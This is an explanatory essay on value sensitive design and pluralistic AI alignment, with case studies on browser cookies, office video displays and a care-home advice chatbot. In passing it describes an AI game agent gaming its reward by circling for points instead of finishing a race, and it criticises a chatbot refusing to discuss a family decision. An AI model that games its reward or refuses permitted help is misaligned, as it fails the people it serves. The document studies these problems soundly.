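# Value sensitive design and the pluralistic alignment of AI systems

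## Values, AI alignment and disagreement: the background

Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account during the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, in research on how people use computers. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations of the values a technology affects. Pluralistic alignment is a set of proposals for AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one set of values or an average. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) formally defined these proposals for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Under their definitions, a model may present every reasonable answer to a question, follow a perspective that the user names, or give each answer as often as some population does.

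Value sensitive design and the proposals for pluralistic alignment come from different fields and are decades apart, but both start from the fact that a system that advises people favours some values over others, and that people disagree about which ones it should favour.

### One request and its possible answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her mother into a care home. Her mother is frail, lives alone, has fallen twice and does not want to go. *When Frail Older People Relocate in Very Old Age* describes similar moves, drawn-out and contested, in which the family wanted safety and the older person wanted to keep her autonomy. Such struggles also came up in six of the 13 interviews in *Experiences of moving an older parent into a care home*, a British study. One participant had wanted his father to move out for many years, without success, because "you can't force him".

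If the chatbot recommends the care home, it puts the mother's safety above her autonomy. If it recommends that the daughter respect the refusal, it does the reverse, and this also affects the daughter, who will have to answer the phone at night. *Ethical dilemmas concerning autonomy*, a study of people with dementia who wish to stay at home, reports cases in which their autonomy conflicted with that of the relatives caring for them, some of whom were losing their own health. So a developer could not settle the matter by telling the chatbot to respect autonomy, because the mother's autonomy may conflict with the daughter's.

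The chatbot might set out the considerations instead of recommending anything. This is less partisan than an order, but someone or something still has to select the considerations. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) prints an answer of this type from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, to a related question about whether to lie to a mother with late-stage dementia about her husband's death. The model wrote that there was "no clear-cut answer", but it framed the case as the mother's autonomy and dignity against her distress, and added that the right choice depends on the individual's own values and beliefs. A person who thinks lying is wrong in itself, even to spare the mother distress, would accept neither the framing nor that claim. One answer from a weak model is poor evidence about current chatbots, but a better model would also have to omit some considerations and put one first.

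Refusing to discuss the matter is no better. The daughter then decides as she would have anyway, which leaves the outcome with the stronger party. In the dementia study, the final decision usually seemed to lie with the family carer, on whom the other person depended. The developer who built in the refusal has also chosen to put caution, or the company's protection from blame, above any help the daughter might have got.

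Every answer favours something, but some answers can be more slanted than others. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a pluralistic answer may never be completely neutral but argue that it can still be fairer than the alternatives. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how far language models lean by comparing their verdicts and reasons with those of Reddit commenters on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the values that the models gave as reasons, compared with 5.5% of those that the commenters gave. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while the commenters' top ten accounted for 35.2% of theirs. The models' verdicts came close to the commenters' where the commenters nearly all agreed, but the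 match worsened as the commenters divided. Reddit commenters are not a sample of humanity, and developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the exact figures may not hold for a chatbot of 2026. The pattern is still a concern because people are most likely to seek advice on the questions that divide them.

### What counts as a value

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Their examples range from children, friendship and education to morning tea and a walk in the woods. The definition is descriptive, so a researcher learns people's values by asking what matters to them or watching what they do, without judging whether they are right.

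Some philosophers restrict the word further. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. On his view, values are what we have reason to value, whether or not anyone does. The two definitions give different results in a case from the British interviews, where a woman looking for a care home for her relatives had to battle with her brother, who opposed the move for financial reasons. In Friedman's sense, the brother's money counts as a value, alongside safety and autonomy. In the stricter sense, someone must first ask whether saving money is a good enough reason to keep frail people out of care.

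The distinction becomes important when a developer turns to surveys for guidance. There is plenty of data, for example, on what people think children owe their parents. In World Values Survey (2023), 62% of 3,036 respondents in China in 2018 agreed strongly that children have a duty to take care of an ill parent, and another 36.2% agreed. The survey's figures for Chile in the same year were 23.7% and 41.1%, with 13.6% disagreeing. (These percentages are unweighted, so they are not national estimates.) Europe is at least as divided. The Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe* reproduces a Twitter user's map of survey results on whether adult children must provide long-term care, with agreement at 93% in Georgia and 16% in the Netherlands. This evidence is second-hand, but the gap would remain large even if both figures were off by several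 points.

A developer can learn from such numbers, for instance, that an answer that takes filial duty for granted will suit most users in one country and few in another. The numbers don't establish what the daughter ought to do. Hess, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) found in *You will take care of me when I am old* that women in Europe support the duty less than men do, and that support is lower in countries where more women are in the labour force. If majority opinion determined the duty itself, a daughter would owe her mother less in countries where more women have jobs. A few philosophers might accept that, but most people who argue about what children owe their parents do not think the answer depends on what most people in their country believe.

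Friedman and colleagues grant the point and say explicitly that "is" does not imply "ought". Their definition therefore gives a designer a place to start looking but leaves open what to do with the findings. The stricter definition has a different problem, because someone must decide which values meet it. Van de Poel suggests that the people involved deliberate together, rather than leaving the decision to designers or their clients. But deliberation produces beliefs about what is worth valuing, and groups can get those wrong too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, accepts the same limit for AI, since in practice a system can align only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself.

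### The technical and the normative part of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides the task into two parts. The technical part is to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. As an example of failure, he cites a boat-racing game in which researchers wanted an artificial player to finish the race but rewarded it for its score. The player went round in circles collecting points and never finished. The normative part is to decide which values or principles to encode. A chatbot that put safety first in every conversation about ageing parents, as its developers intended, would be a technical success, but a parent could still object to that priority.

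"Intentions or values" also covers several targets that can require different actions. Gabriel lists six: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences that her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. If the daughter asks for a letter that will talk her mother into moving, a system that follows instructions writes it, while one that follows intentions might infer that she wants her mother to be safe and suggest a carer who visits daily. Revealed preferences can mislead because people adapt to what they have, and a woman who has had little help all her life may ask for none. An account based on interests has to settle whose interests count, and Gabriel says that it needs further principles for trading one person's claims against another's. He favours values, in the form of principles that combine a person's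 own direction with limits on what the system may do for her, but people disagree about which principles are right.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can finish the technical part first and load in whichever values society settles on later. His doubt concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This has the same structure as utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A right such as "never move a competent adult against her will" forbids an act however much good it would do, whereas a system that maximises a score for well-being will weigh the mother's refusal against the broken hips it expects to prevent. Gabriel claims only that the methods may influence which values engineers can encode. In support, he says that most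 artificial agents could not handle the concept of a reason, a point that is dated now that chatbots produce reasons on request. But developers still train chatbots to maximise a reward, so his main worry stands.

Another hope is that a system could learn values from examples of human behaviour, so that nobody has to write them down. Gabriel replies that choosing the examples raises the same normative question. Somebody has to decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who act badly, and people's existing choices may be mistaken. Value sensitive design and pluralistic alignment both address the normative part of alignment, and the usual way of training a chatbot shows why they are needed.

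### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model to give the kind of answers that human raters preferred in comparisons. Developers start with a model that has already learned to continue text. They have it write two or more answers to the same request, and raters mark the one they think is better. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would pick by giving each answer a score. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score highly, subtracting a penalty when it drifts far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

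Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. Developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, again relative to the starting model. Both methods use the same kind of human input, judgments that one answer is better than another.

Suppose that sixty out of a hundred raters prefer an answer to the care-home request that sides with the mother's wishes, and forty prefer one that sides with her safety. A standard reward model has no information about who is asking or who did the rating, so it gives each answer a single score, and the first answer scores higher. Training then moves the chatbot towards that answer for every user, including those who would have preferred the other. Sorensen and colleagues describe this as fitting the model to the "average" human preference,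 and they object that it treats the variation between people as noise. Averaging is sensible when raters disagree only because some of them are tired or careless, but it is much harder to defend when they disagree because they weigh a parent's freedom differently.

The comparisons also leave out why a rater chose an answer. One rater may side with the mother out of respect for her freedom, another because care homes are expensive. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether such differences matter to people who want advice. They measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States and showed them three artificial advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their values but recommended the option those values counted against. They chose it 40% of the time, about ten percentage points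 more often than the adviser that recommended their favoured option for reasons they did not share. The preference weakened when the researchers asked which adviser people would use for new tasks, and all the dilemmas were hypothetical. Still, a developer who records only which answer raters preferred loses information that these participants cared about.

Developers can change the raters, the raters' instructions or the rule for combining their votes, but each change will favour some users' values over others'. They could also have the chatbot present several answers, or let the daughter choose which outlook it argues from. Someone must still judge which answers are reasonable and which outlooks are acceptable, so it is an open question whether alignment can be plural or whether every plural arrangement must ultimately depend on one account of the good.

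## How a technology can carry values

A chatbot that recommends a care home for a user's mother puts safety above autonomy. But the chatbot has nothing at stake, so it is unclear whether that value belongs to the chatbot, the people who built it or the people who use it. Philosophers argued over the same question about bridges, knives and guns long before chatbots existed. The answer matters to anyone who wants to design for values, because designers cannot build values into a technology if those values come only from use.

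### The case for neutrality

On one common view, technology is neutral and only how people use it is good or bad. Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, illustrates this view with a hammer, which can drive nails, flatten dough, hold down a pile of paper or kill someone. These uses have so little in common that it is hard to name any effect of the hammer itself. Philosophers rarely defend neutrality explicitly, and Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception.

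Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, argues that only people have values, because values are what motivate people to bring about the states of affairs they prefer, and only people have motives. He challenges anyone who disagrees to point to a value in an artefact. The drawing of an overpass shows its height along with many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one of them as a prejudice. Pitt adds that even if artefacts could contain values, they would contain far too many, because engineers, managers and marketing staff all make decisions according to their own values, and there is no principled way to pick out one value as the artefact's.

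Asking someone to point to a value is asking for the wrong kind of evidence. An engineer can calculate from the numbers that a weak bridge is dangerous, even though nobody can see the danger in its drawing. Similarly, the claim that an overpass excludes bus passengers is about how its height affects buses, which anyone can check. The fallback argument works better against claims about motives than against claims about effects, since a hundred people with different motives can still produce a design with one marked effect.

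Pitt suspects that people who deny that technology is neutral want to blame machines for what people do. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, he says, the fault lies with whoever neglected, made or fitted the brakes. This is true, but it does not show that technology is neutral. Brey, for example, rejects neutrality and also denies that computer systems bear moral responsibility.

### Winner's bridges

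Pitt's overpass comes from Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artefacts can have political consequences. In his best-known example, the New York official Robert Moses had overpasses built too low for city buses in order to keep inner-city residents, who depended on those buses, away from the beaches of Long Island. Woolgar and Cooper disputed the story in a 1999 article, and in their subtitle they counted it among the "urban legends" of research on science and technology. The story is therefore poor evidence of what Moses did.

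The argument does not depend on Moses, however. Brey adapts the example into a hypothetical overpass 180 centimetres high, which stops all taller traffic. If it crosses the main road to an island, and most cars fit under it but buses do not, it keeps buses off the island. If most white residents also own cars and most black residents travel by bus, it gives white residents easy access and denies it to black residents. Brey's conclusion depends on the height of the overpass and on how each group travels, and it would hold even if the builders had never thought about race.

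Brey generalises this by defining a built-in consequence as one that tends to occur in all of an artefact's central uses, meaning the accepted and frequent uses that explain why people keep making and buying it. A petrol car burns fuel and emits greenhouse gases whether its owner is commuting, carrying passengers or driving for pleasure. It does neither as a museum piece or a barricade, but those uses are peripheral. For Brey, an embedded value is a built-in tendency to promote or harm a value. Software that contains spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, so harm to privacy is embedded in it. A built-in tendency can still be avoidable, since a petrol car's owner could fit a device that captures its emissions. Such tendencies are easiest to identify where people use an artefact in one fixed setting.

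### Society and the interactional view

The view that society alone supplies values is the opposite extreme from the view that artefacts contain them. On this view, the exclusion caused by the same low bridge comes entirely from poverty and segregation, because the bridge would exclude nobody in a city where everyone owned a car. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) come close to this view in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, where they argue that people attribute values to AI and that the values remain in human beings. But they reject a strict choice between the two views, because the artefact's characteristics are among people's reasons for attributing values to it.

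Friedman's position, which she calls interactional, lies between the extremes. A technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but its users decide what happens. Friedman and colleagues give the example of video systems that let co-workers see into one another's offices. Some systems show a blurred view, which favours privacy, while others show clearly who is present and what they are doing, which favours the group's awareness of its members. Replacing one system with the other would make a difference to the same staff in the same building, so society alone does not supply the values. The image does not determine the outcome either, since staff with a clear view could agree to leave the cameras off after lunch.

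This is the most plausible of the four positions, partly because it is the most modest. It explains why design is worth the effort without implying that a good design guarantees a good result. It does not settle how strong a tendency must be to count as a value of the technology, or whether it matters that someone intended it.

### Three sources of bias

Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already studied bias in computer systems, which is often unintended. In 1996 they defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups. Both conditions are necessary, so a program that makes the same harmless error every day is not biased, nor is one that treats a single person unfairly because of a random fault.

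They distinguished three sources of such bias:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society's institutions, practices and attitudes, and a designer can reproduce it without noticing. Loan software that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is an example.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers solve a technical problem. A database that matches organ donors with patients has to display the patients in some order, and those on the first screen have an advantage over those on later screens.
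- **Emergent bias** appears only after people start using a system, often because the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. A later case fits the description: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Internet trolls organised to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was publishing racist, sexist and antisemitic messages.

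The classification is useful because each source calls for a different remedy. The donor database needs another way of displaying names, but changing the display would not help an applicant whose surname counts against her. In each case, the result can be unfair without anyone wanting it to be.

### When an artefact embodies a value

Van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can Technology Embody Values?*, set a stricter standard that includes intention. They argue that the properties designers give an artefact can be the source of a final value, which is something valuable for its own sake, such as safety. A defender of neutrality has to deny this, but can accept, as everyone does, that a knife is useful for cutting. That usefulness is only instrumental value, and van de Poel and Kroes doubt that it is a real value at all, because the fact that a knife cuts well gives nobody a reason to cut. They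 also do not claim that a piece of steel is valuable regardless of its relation to people.

On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and using it is conducive to that value in appropriate circumstances. Using the artefact must also serve the value *because* people designed it to do so.

A sea dike embodies safety. Engineers design dikes to protect the people behind them from flooding, the legal norms for dikes rest on the value of safety, and a sound dike does keep people safe. Someone can kill with a bread knife, but the knife does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. It does not embody health either. Cutting bread may help people to stay healthy, but the knife's function is only to cut. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being because it fails to serve the patient's well-being, even though its designers meant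 it to.

The link excludes lucky results. Suppose a dike leaks but looks so alarming that everyone moves to higher ground. Its designers wanted people to be safe, and people are now safer, but the dike does not embody safety, because its protective design is not what made them safer.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

The two conditions distinguish intended, embodied and realised values, which people easily confuse. The intended value is what the designers aimed for. The embodied value is an intended value that the artefact also serves when people use it properly. The realised value is what results from actual use. Designers may intend a self-driving car to be safe and still fail to make it so. A single fatal crash is also not enough to show that the car is unsafe by design, because exceptional circumstances or misuse may have caused it.

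Van de Poel uses these distinctions to work out what needs changing when the results disappoint. Suppose a developer designs a chatbot to respect the autonomy of older people, and tests show that it does so when families use it as intended. If a daughter then feeds it selected facts until it writes a letter that frightens her mother into moving, the developer may only need to change how people use it, for instance through clearer instructions. If the chatbot sides with the family however people use it, the developer must change the design. If it respects the mother's autonomy as planned but the daughter's health collapses, the developer has to reconsider the intended values and add one that was missing. Users can also help redesign the chatbot, because on this account an artefact is a physical structure together with a plan for its use, and people who devise and spread a new plan have partly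 redesigned it.

Johnson and Verdicchio test this scheme on the Iron Dome, an Israeli system that uses AI to intercept missiles. Its designers intended it to defend Israeli lives. Suppose it does so until Hamas finds a tactic that defeats it. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the system has then lost the value, although nobody has changed the code. Van de Poel could reply that the system still embodies the value but no longer realises it. This reply works at first, but if every attacker adopts the new tactic, it becomes hard to maintain that the appropriate circumstances are still the old ones. Van de Poel's account has no rule for when those circumstances change.

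### What AI adds

Van de Poel extended the account to AI in 2020. Like other systems that depend on both people and machines, an AI system in his view contains technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, by which he means rules that people follow, such as traffic laws. AI adds artificial agents and technical norms. Artificial agents are programs or robots that act on their own, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. Technical norms are rules in code that govern these agents, as institutions govern people. An artificial agent can embody values because people design it, but it cannot embed values in anything else because, he thinks, it has no intentions.

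In a chatbot service, the language model would be the artificial agent, and a coded rule that blocks certain answers would be a technical norm. The company's policies are institutions, and its staff, raters and users are human agents. The whole system can embody a value even if some parts do not, as long as it serves that value because of the parts people designed to serve it. A company could therefore protect the care-home family's privacy through a rule that deletes their conversations, even if the model was not designed to protect privacy.

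Unlike a dike, an artificial agent can learn, and it may adapt until it no longer serves a value that its designers put in. Van de Poel calls this disembodying the value. He suggests limiting how far an agent can adapt, making some technical norms unchangeable, and having people monitor the system and redesign it when necessary. His description fits Tay better than a chatbot whose underlying model stays fixed between updates. For such a chatbot, the comparable risk is that developers retrain the model for another purpose and weaken an earlier value without noticing.

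He also distinguishes between agents that designers build on an explicit ethical theory and agents that pick up values from their environment. The second kind embody no values at first, and they may pick up bad values as well as good ones. A language model that has learned from a vast amount of human text is largely of the second kind, although its developers then train it towards aims of their own.

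### A leaning that nobody intended

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on web text and raters' comparisons of responses, and the chatbot's answers about taxes and immigration turn out to favour one political side, though nobody at the company wanted this. This is realistic because training can shift the opinions a model expresses.

On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the chatbot does not embody the leaning, because nobody designed it to lean. Van de Poel considers a similar case, a recommender system that steers users into groups of like-minded people, and concedes that this conclusion may seem mistaken. He keeps the intention condition because he thinks that without it a bread knife would embody killing, and every artefact would embody whatever anyone could do with it. He prefers to say that the recommender system fails to embody a good value, such as respect or truth. Once designers learn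 that harm occurs systematically, they are obliged to design against it.

For the chatbot, this means the company must work towards even-handedness once it knows about the leaning. That result is sensible, but the bread knife example is a weak reason to require intention. Brey's definition has no intention condition and still excludes killing, because killing is not a central use of bread knives. His definition also covers a car's emissions, which van de Poel and Kroes accept as a result of its design but set aside as unintended.

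In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk objects that the intention account makes values "epistemically opaque", or hard to know, and does not allow them to change. The objection about change is overstated, given what van de Poel says about redesign. The objection about opacity is stronger, especially for language models. Anyone can look up the legal norms for a dike, but an outsider cannot easily find out what a company's staff intended, and the raters and the writers of the training text had their own intentions. A company that never examined its chatbot for political slant could also truthfully say that it intended none. The intention account would then imply that the chatbot embodies no political leaning, which would be an odd result of the company's ignorance.

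Even without the intention condition, it is unclear whether a general chatbot meets Brey's definition, because he requires the tendency to appear in all central uses, and people use such a chatbot to fix code and translate letters as well as to discuss politics. A chatbot that a newspaper offers its readers for voting advice would clearly qualify. Whether a general chatbot does depends on whether political conversation counts as a use in its own right. It seems reasonable to assess each major use separately, but that would change Brey's definition.

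### Affordances and co-production

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. A knife with a handle is valuable in a kitchen because it is easy to grip and use there, whatever its maker intended. A researcher would identify a chatbot's values by studying what it leads people to do. If undecided voters who ask it about a tax proposal tend to end up supporting the proposal, and would not have done so after an even-handed answer, the chatbot leans towards the proposal, whether or not anyone intended it to. The same chatbot might have no such effect on a committed opponent who asks it for counterarguments.

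This makes values open to experiment and lets them change as users change, which answers both of Klenk's complaints. The drawback is that the chatbot has no single leaning, because it affects different people differently. Johnson and Verdicchio add that Klenk is wrong to place affordances in the artefact, because a handle affords gripping only to someone with a hand. They also warn that focusing on users can lead us to overlook everyone else. In the care-home case, the mother may have to move even though she never uses the chatbot.

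Johnson and Verdicchio's own account is co-production, the idea that technology and society shape each other. They distinguish AI as code from AI as a whole system of code, people and social arrangements, and they argue that values make sense only in the whole system. Their main example is an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, who placed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers compete hardest to reach young women, which raises the price of reaching them, and the network's automated auction took price into account. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the gender bias came from the code together with the advertisers' preferences and the meaning people gave to the outcome, and was not in the code itself.

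Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that a series of ones and zeros could carry a human notion, but the same reasoning would apply to ink on paper, and people reasonably call a book racist. The code also contributes to the outcome, even if context matters. An auction with a rule for equal exposure would have shown the advertisement to more women in the same society. They can accept this, since they allow that redesign can fix some of the problems. Their disagreement with van de Poel is therefore smaller than it looks, especially as he too counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system.

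Co-production does matter for how developers correct the chatbot's leaning. Before they retrain the model, they need to decide what would count as even-handed, and for whom. They cannot work this out from the code, or treat the leaning as simply an error to measure and train away, because "left" and "right" get their meaning from political life. An answer in favour of public health insurance, for example, is partisan in one country and common ground in another.

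## Value sensitive design as a working method

Developers who want to correct a chatbot's political slant have to decide what an even-handed answer would be, find out how people with different politics interpret its current answers, and work out which part of its training caused the slant. Friedman and colleagues call these conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers who follow value sensitive design carry out all three and use what they learn in each to correct the others.

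### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. They do this mostly through reading and argument, and produce a list of affected people and a working definition of each important value. The choice of definition can change how a technology is judged. Friedman and colleagues treat trust as a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to others but believes they would not harm her. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report by an American advisory board on computing, instead applied the word to systems that perform as expected, for instance securely and reliably. An online shop could meet the report's definition because its website never fails or leaks data, even if its owners cheat their customers.

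In an empirical investigation, designers study people through surveys, interviews, observation, experiments or measurements of the body. They examine how people understand a value, what they would give up for it and whether they act as they say they do. Once a design exists, designers can use the same methods to test whether it works.

A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself. Designers can examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new system to support one. Fuchs, for example, developed a notification service for co-workers in which one person's wish for privacy overrides her colleagues' wish to know what she is doing. Designers can use a technical investigation to learn what a browser does with a user's data, but they need an empirical one to learn whether the user knows about it.

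The investigations have no fixed order, and designers usually return to each. If interviews show that a definition leaves out something people care about, the designers have to revise the definition and check the software against it again. An early project on web browsers went through such a cycle.

### Informed consent to cookies

A cookie is a small file that a website stores through the user's browser, often to recognise her later. In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to design a browser that supported informed consent.

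They started with a conceptual investigation of what informed consent is. They drew on the ethics of research with human subjects, including the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles from 1978, and arrived at five criteria:

- Disclosure means giving the user accurate information about the benefits and harms she can reasonably expect.
- Comprehension means that she interprets this information correctly.
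- Voluntariness means that nobody controls or coerces her.
- Competence means that she has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- Agreement means that she has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and that she can withdraw later.

The team then used the criteria to review the two main browsers of the time, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, over five years from 1995. Millett, Friedman and Felten concluded in *Cookies and web browser design* that the browsers had improved but that "some startling problems" remained, and they proposed remedies for six of them. By 1999, users could see more of what cookies were doing and had more ways to refuse them. But the browsers still failed on disclosure because they did not explain what good or harm a particular cookie might do. They also still accepted every cookie by default, as in 1995, so a novice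 who never opened the settings had not agreed to any of them. Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies, which come from sites other than the one they are visiting, one at a time. Neither browser alerted users when a site wanted to use, rather than store, a cookie.

The review depended on the definition. Without it, an engineer could have counted the new settings and reported steady progress.

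In a second technical investigation, the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. They added a sidebar that showed a new entry whenever a site set a cookie, in red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. A user could ignore the sidebar and still notice activity out of the corner of her eye. If she clicked on an entry, she could learn about that cookie and manage it when it mattered.

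User tests during development led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who have to answer many trivial requests may become numb and give too little attention to an important one. If the requests become intolerable, people stop considering them and accept or decline by rote. A browser that asked about every cookie would nominally do well on disclosure and agreement but make real consent less likely. The original criteria probably omitted distraction because they came from research ethics, where a scientist asks a volunteer for consent once or twice, not many times an hour.

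So an empirical result changed the concept the project had started with. The study is good evidence that the three investigations can inform one another, but weaker evidence that the resulting browser was better. Friedman and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and say that the tests validated the design, but their account omits how many users were tested and how many more of them understood what they were accepting.

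### Office workers and passers-by

The browser study focused on users, who are direct stakeholders, meaning people who interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are affected by a system without interacting with it, and designers often forget them. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers have often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy. One person can be both kinds of stakeholder, such as a city planner who uses a traffic simulation at work and lives in the city she is planning.

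A project called "Room with a View" shows what designers can miss if they consult only direct stakeholders. The psychologist Peter Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wanted to know whether a large screen showing a live outdoor scene could help people who work in offices without windows. Earlier research had found that hospital patients recovered better from surgery when their view was of trees rather than a brick wall. Kahn's team put a high-definition camera on a university building and showed the plaza and fountain below on a plasma display in an office.

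The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the values at stake for them were health, emotional well-being and creativity. But people walking through the plaza also appeared on a screen inside without knowing it. By the criteria of the browser study, they had not consented, since nobody had told them about the camera and they could decline only by taking another route. The researchers recognised this during their first conceptual investigation and added a survey of 750 passers-by and in-depth interviews with 30.

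*The watcher and the watched* (Friedman et al., 2006) reports the results and also covers interviews with people inside the office, for a total of 120 interviews. Most participants thought that people keep some privacy even in a public place. In the survey, 55% expressed some concern about having their image collected there and displayed elsewhere. More women than men were concerned, whether the image would appear nearby or in Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it.

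The researchers also asked both groups of stakeholders some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more concerned than men who had watched the screen, while women were equally concerned in either position. A team that interviewed only male office workers would therefore have underestimated the problem. Interviews with female office workers would have revealed more of it, which suggests that people who are not being filmed can also report the harm. The study shows that a person's position can affect their judgment of a technology, and that this effect may differ between groups.

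In the University of Washington news release *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006), the researchers suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and carry this concern into more of their roles in life. The interviews partly support this, because people's reasons often involved physical harm and psychological well-being as well as consent. But everyone surveyed was crossing one American plaza, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

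### Did the screen help?

The benefits to office workers were less certain. According to Newsweek (2009), an earlier study by the same researchers had found that workers with plasma "views" had a greater sense of well-being and clearer thinking. *A Plasma Display Window* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) compared the screen with a real window, using three groups of 30 participants. One group sat in an office with a window overlooking a natural scene, another saw essentially the same scene live on a plasma display, and the third faced a blank wall.

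The Center for Health Design (2015), an American organisation that promotes research on healthcare buildings, describes the procedure in a summary of the study. The student participants waited for five minutes, did four tasks, such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, and then waited again. Before each of these six activities, a researcher came in with instructions, which raised the participants' heart rate slightly. The team measured how fast their heart rate came down, while a camera recorded where they were looking.

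Heart rates fell faster with the glass window than with the blank wall, but no faster with the plasma display than with the wall. Participants looked at the display as often as at the window but for less time in total, and more looking was associated with faster recovery only in the window group. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suspect that participants knew the view on the screen was less real. Technical limitations of the display, such as its lack of depth, could also explain the result.

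The researchers could not assign people fully at random, because installing the display took so much work that they ran all the plasma sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five. The window also let in daylight, which may have helped on its own, although variation in the amount of light made no significant difference. Both problems mainly affect the comparison between the window and the other conditions. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit from the display. Recovery from mild stress is only one kind of well-being, so the result does not refute the workers who had said they felt better.

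Still, the case for the display was now weaker, because it rested mainly on how people said they felt, while the objections of the people in the plaza were as strong as before. Friedman and colleagues had already cautiously concluded from early results that architects should put real nature within view and not rely on a digital substitute. The question also mattered beyond offices, since they had heard from Boeing that engineers might like to build aeroplanes without passenger windows to save money and fuel.

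*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) cites this experiment for the claim that such displays "may provide physiological benefits" to office workers, although the experiment tested for a physiological benefit and did not find one.

### From stakeholders to values

Both projects started with the people affected and worked out the values from there in roughly the same way, which Friedman and colleagues set out as practical advice. Designers may begin with a value, a technology or a setting. They then identify the stakeholders, list how each group could gain or lose, and ask which value each gain or loss involves.

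Suppose a company is designing a chatbot for families who are deciding about care. Its direct stakeholders are the people who will consult it, such as the daughter in the care-home case. The indirect stakeholders include her mother, the brother who may have to pay and the staff of the care home. Friedman and colleagues concede that some designs affect every human being, so their rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. The mother is strongly affected, since she may lose her home. If dementia prevents her from taking part in the design, someone should represent her interests.

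The daughter might sleep more and worry less. The mother might be safer, or she might have to leave her home because of advice she never saw. Some effects correspond directly to a value. If the chatbot stores details of the mother's illness and the company sells them, the mother loses privacy. Other effects involve several values. The daughter's relief matters to her health, but it could also matter to her freedom and her relationship with her mother. The designers then define the main values, as the browser team did with consent, and look for conflicts between them.

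Friedman and colleagues provide a table of 13 values that technology often affects, including privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability and calmness. They say the list is incomplete, and in the 2017 survey they warn that designers can misuse such lists by treating the listed values as more important than others. In the care-home case, for example, a designer who worked only from the table would find the mother's autonomy and the daughter's welfare but miss a child's duty to her parents, which almost all Chinese respondents in the World Values Survey endorsed.

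Interviews can fill such gaps, particularly if the interviewer keeps asking why. Friedman and colleagues imagine older people evaluating a video system that would let their families check on them. One might say that she doesn't mind her family knowing she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why, she might explain that she has a new friend and that it is none of their business. A designer who recorded only that she disliked the system might drop it, but her answer suggests a version that reports a visit without showing the visitor.

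### Scenarios, sketches and sources

The 2017 survey describes 14 methods for such work, most of which researchers invented or substantially adapted for value sensitive design. One is the value scenario, a short story about a technology in use. Designers have long written stories about a user and a product, but a value scenario also covers indirect stakeholders and the effects of the technology once it is widespread and people have used it for years.

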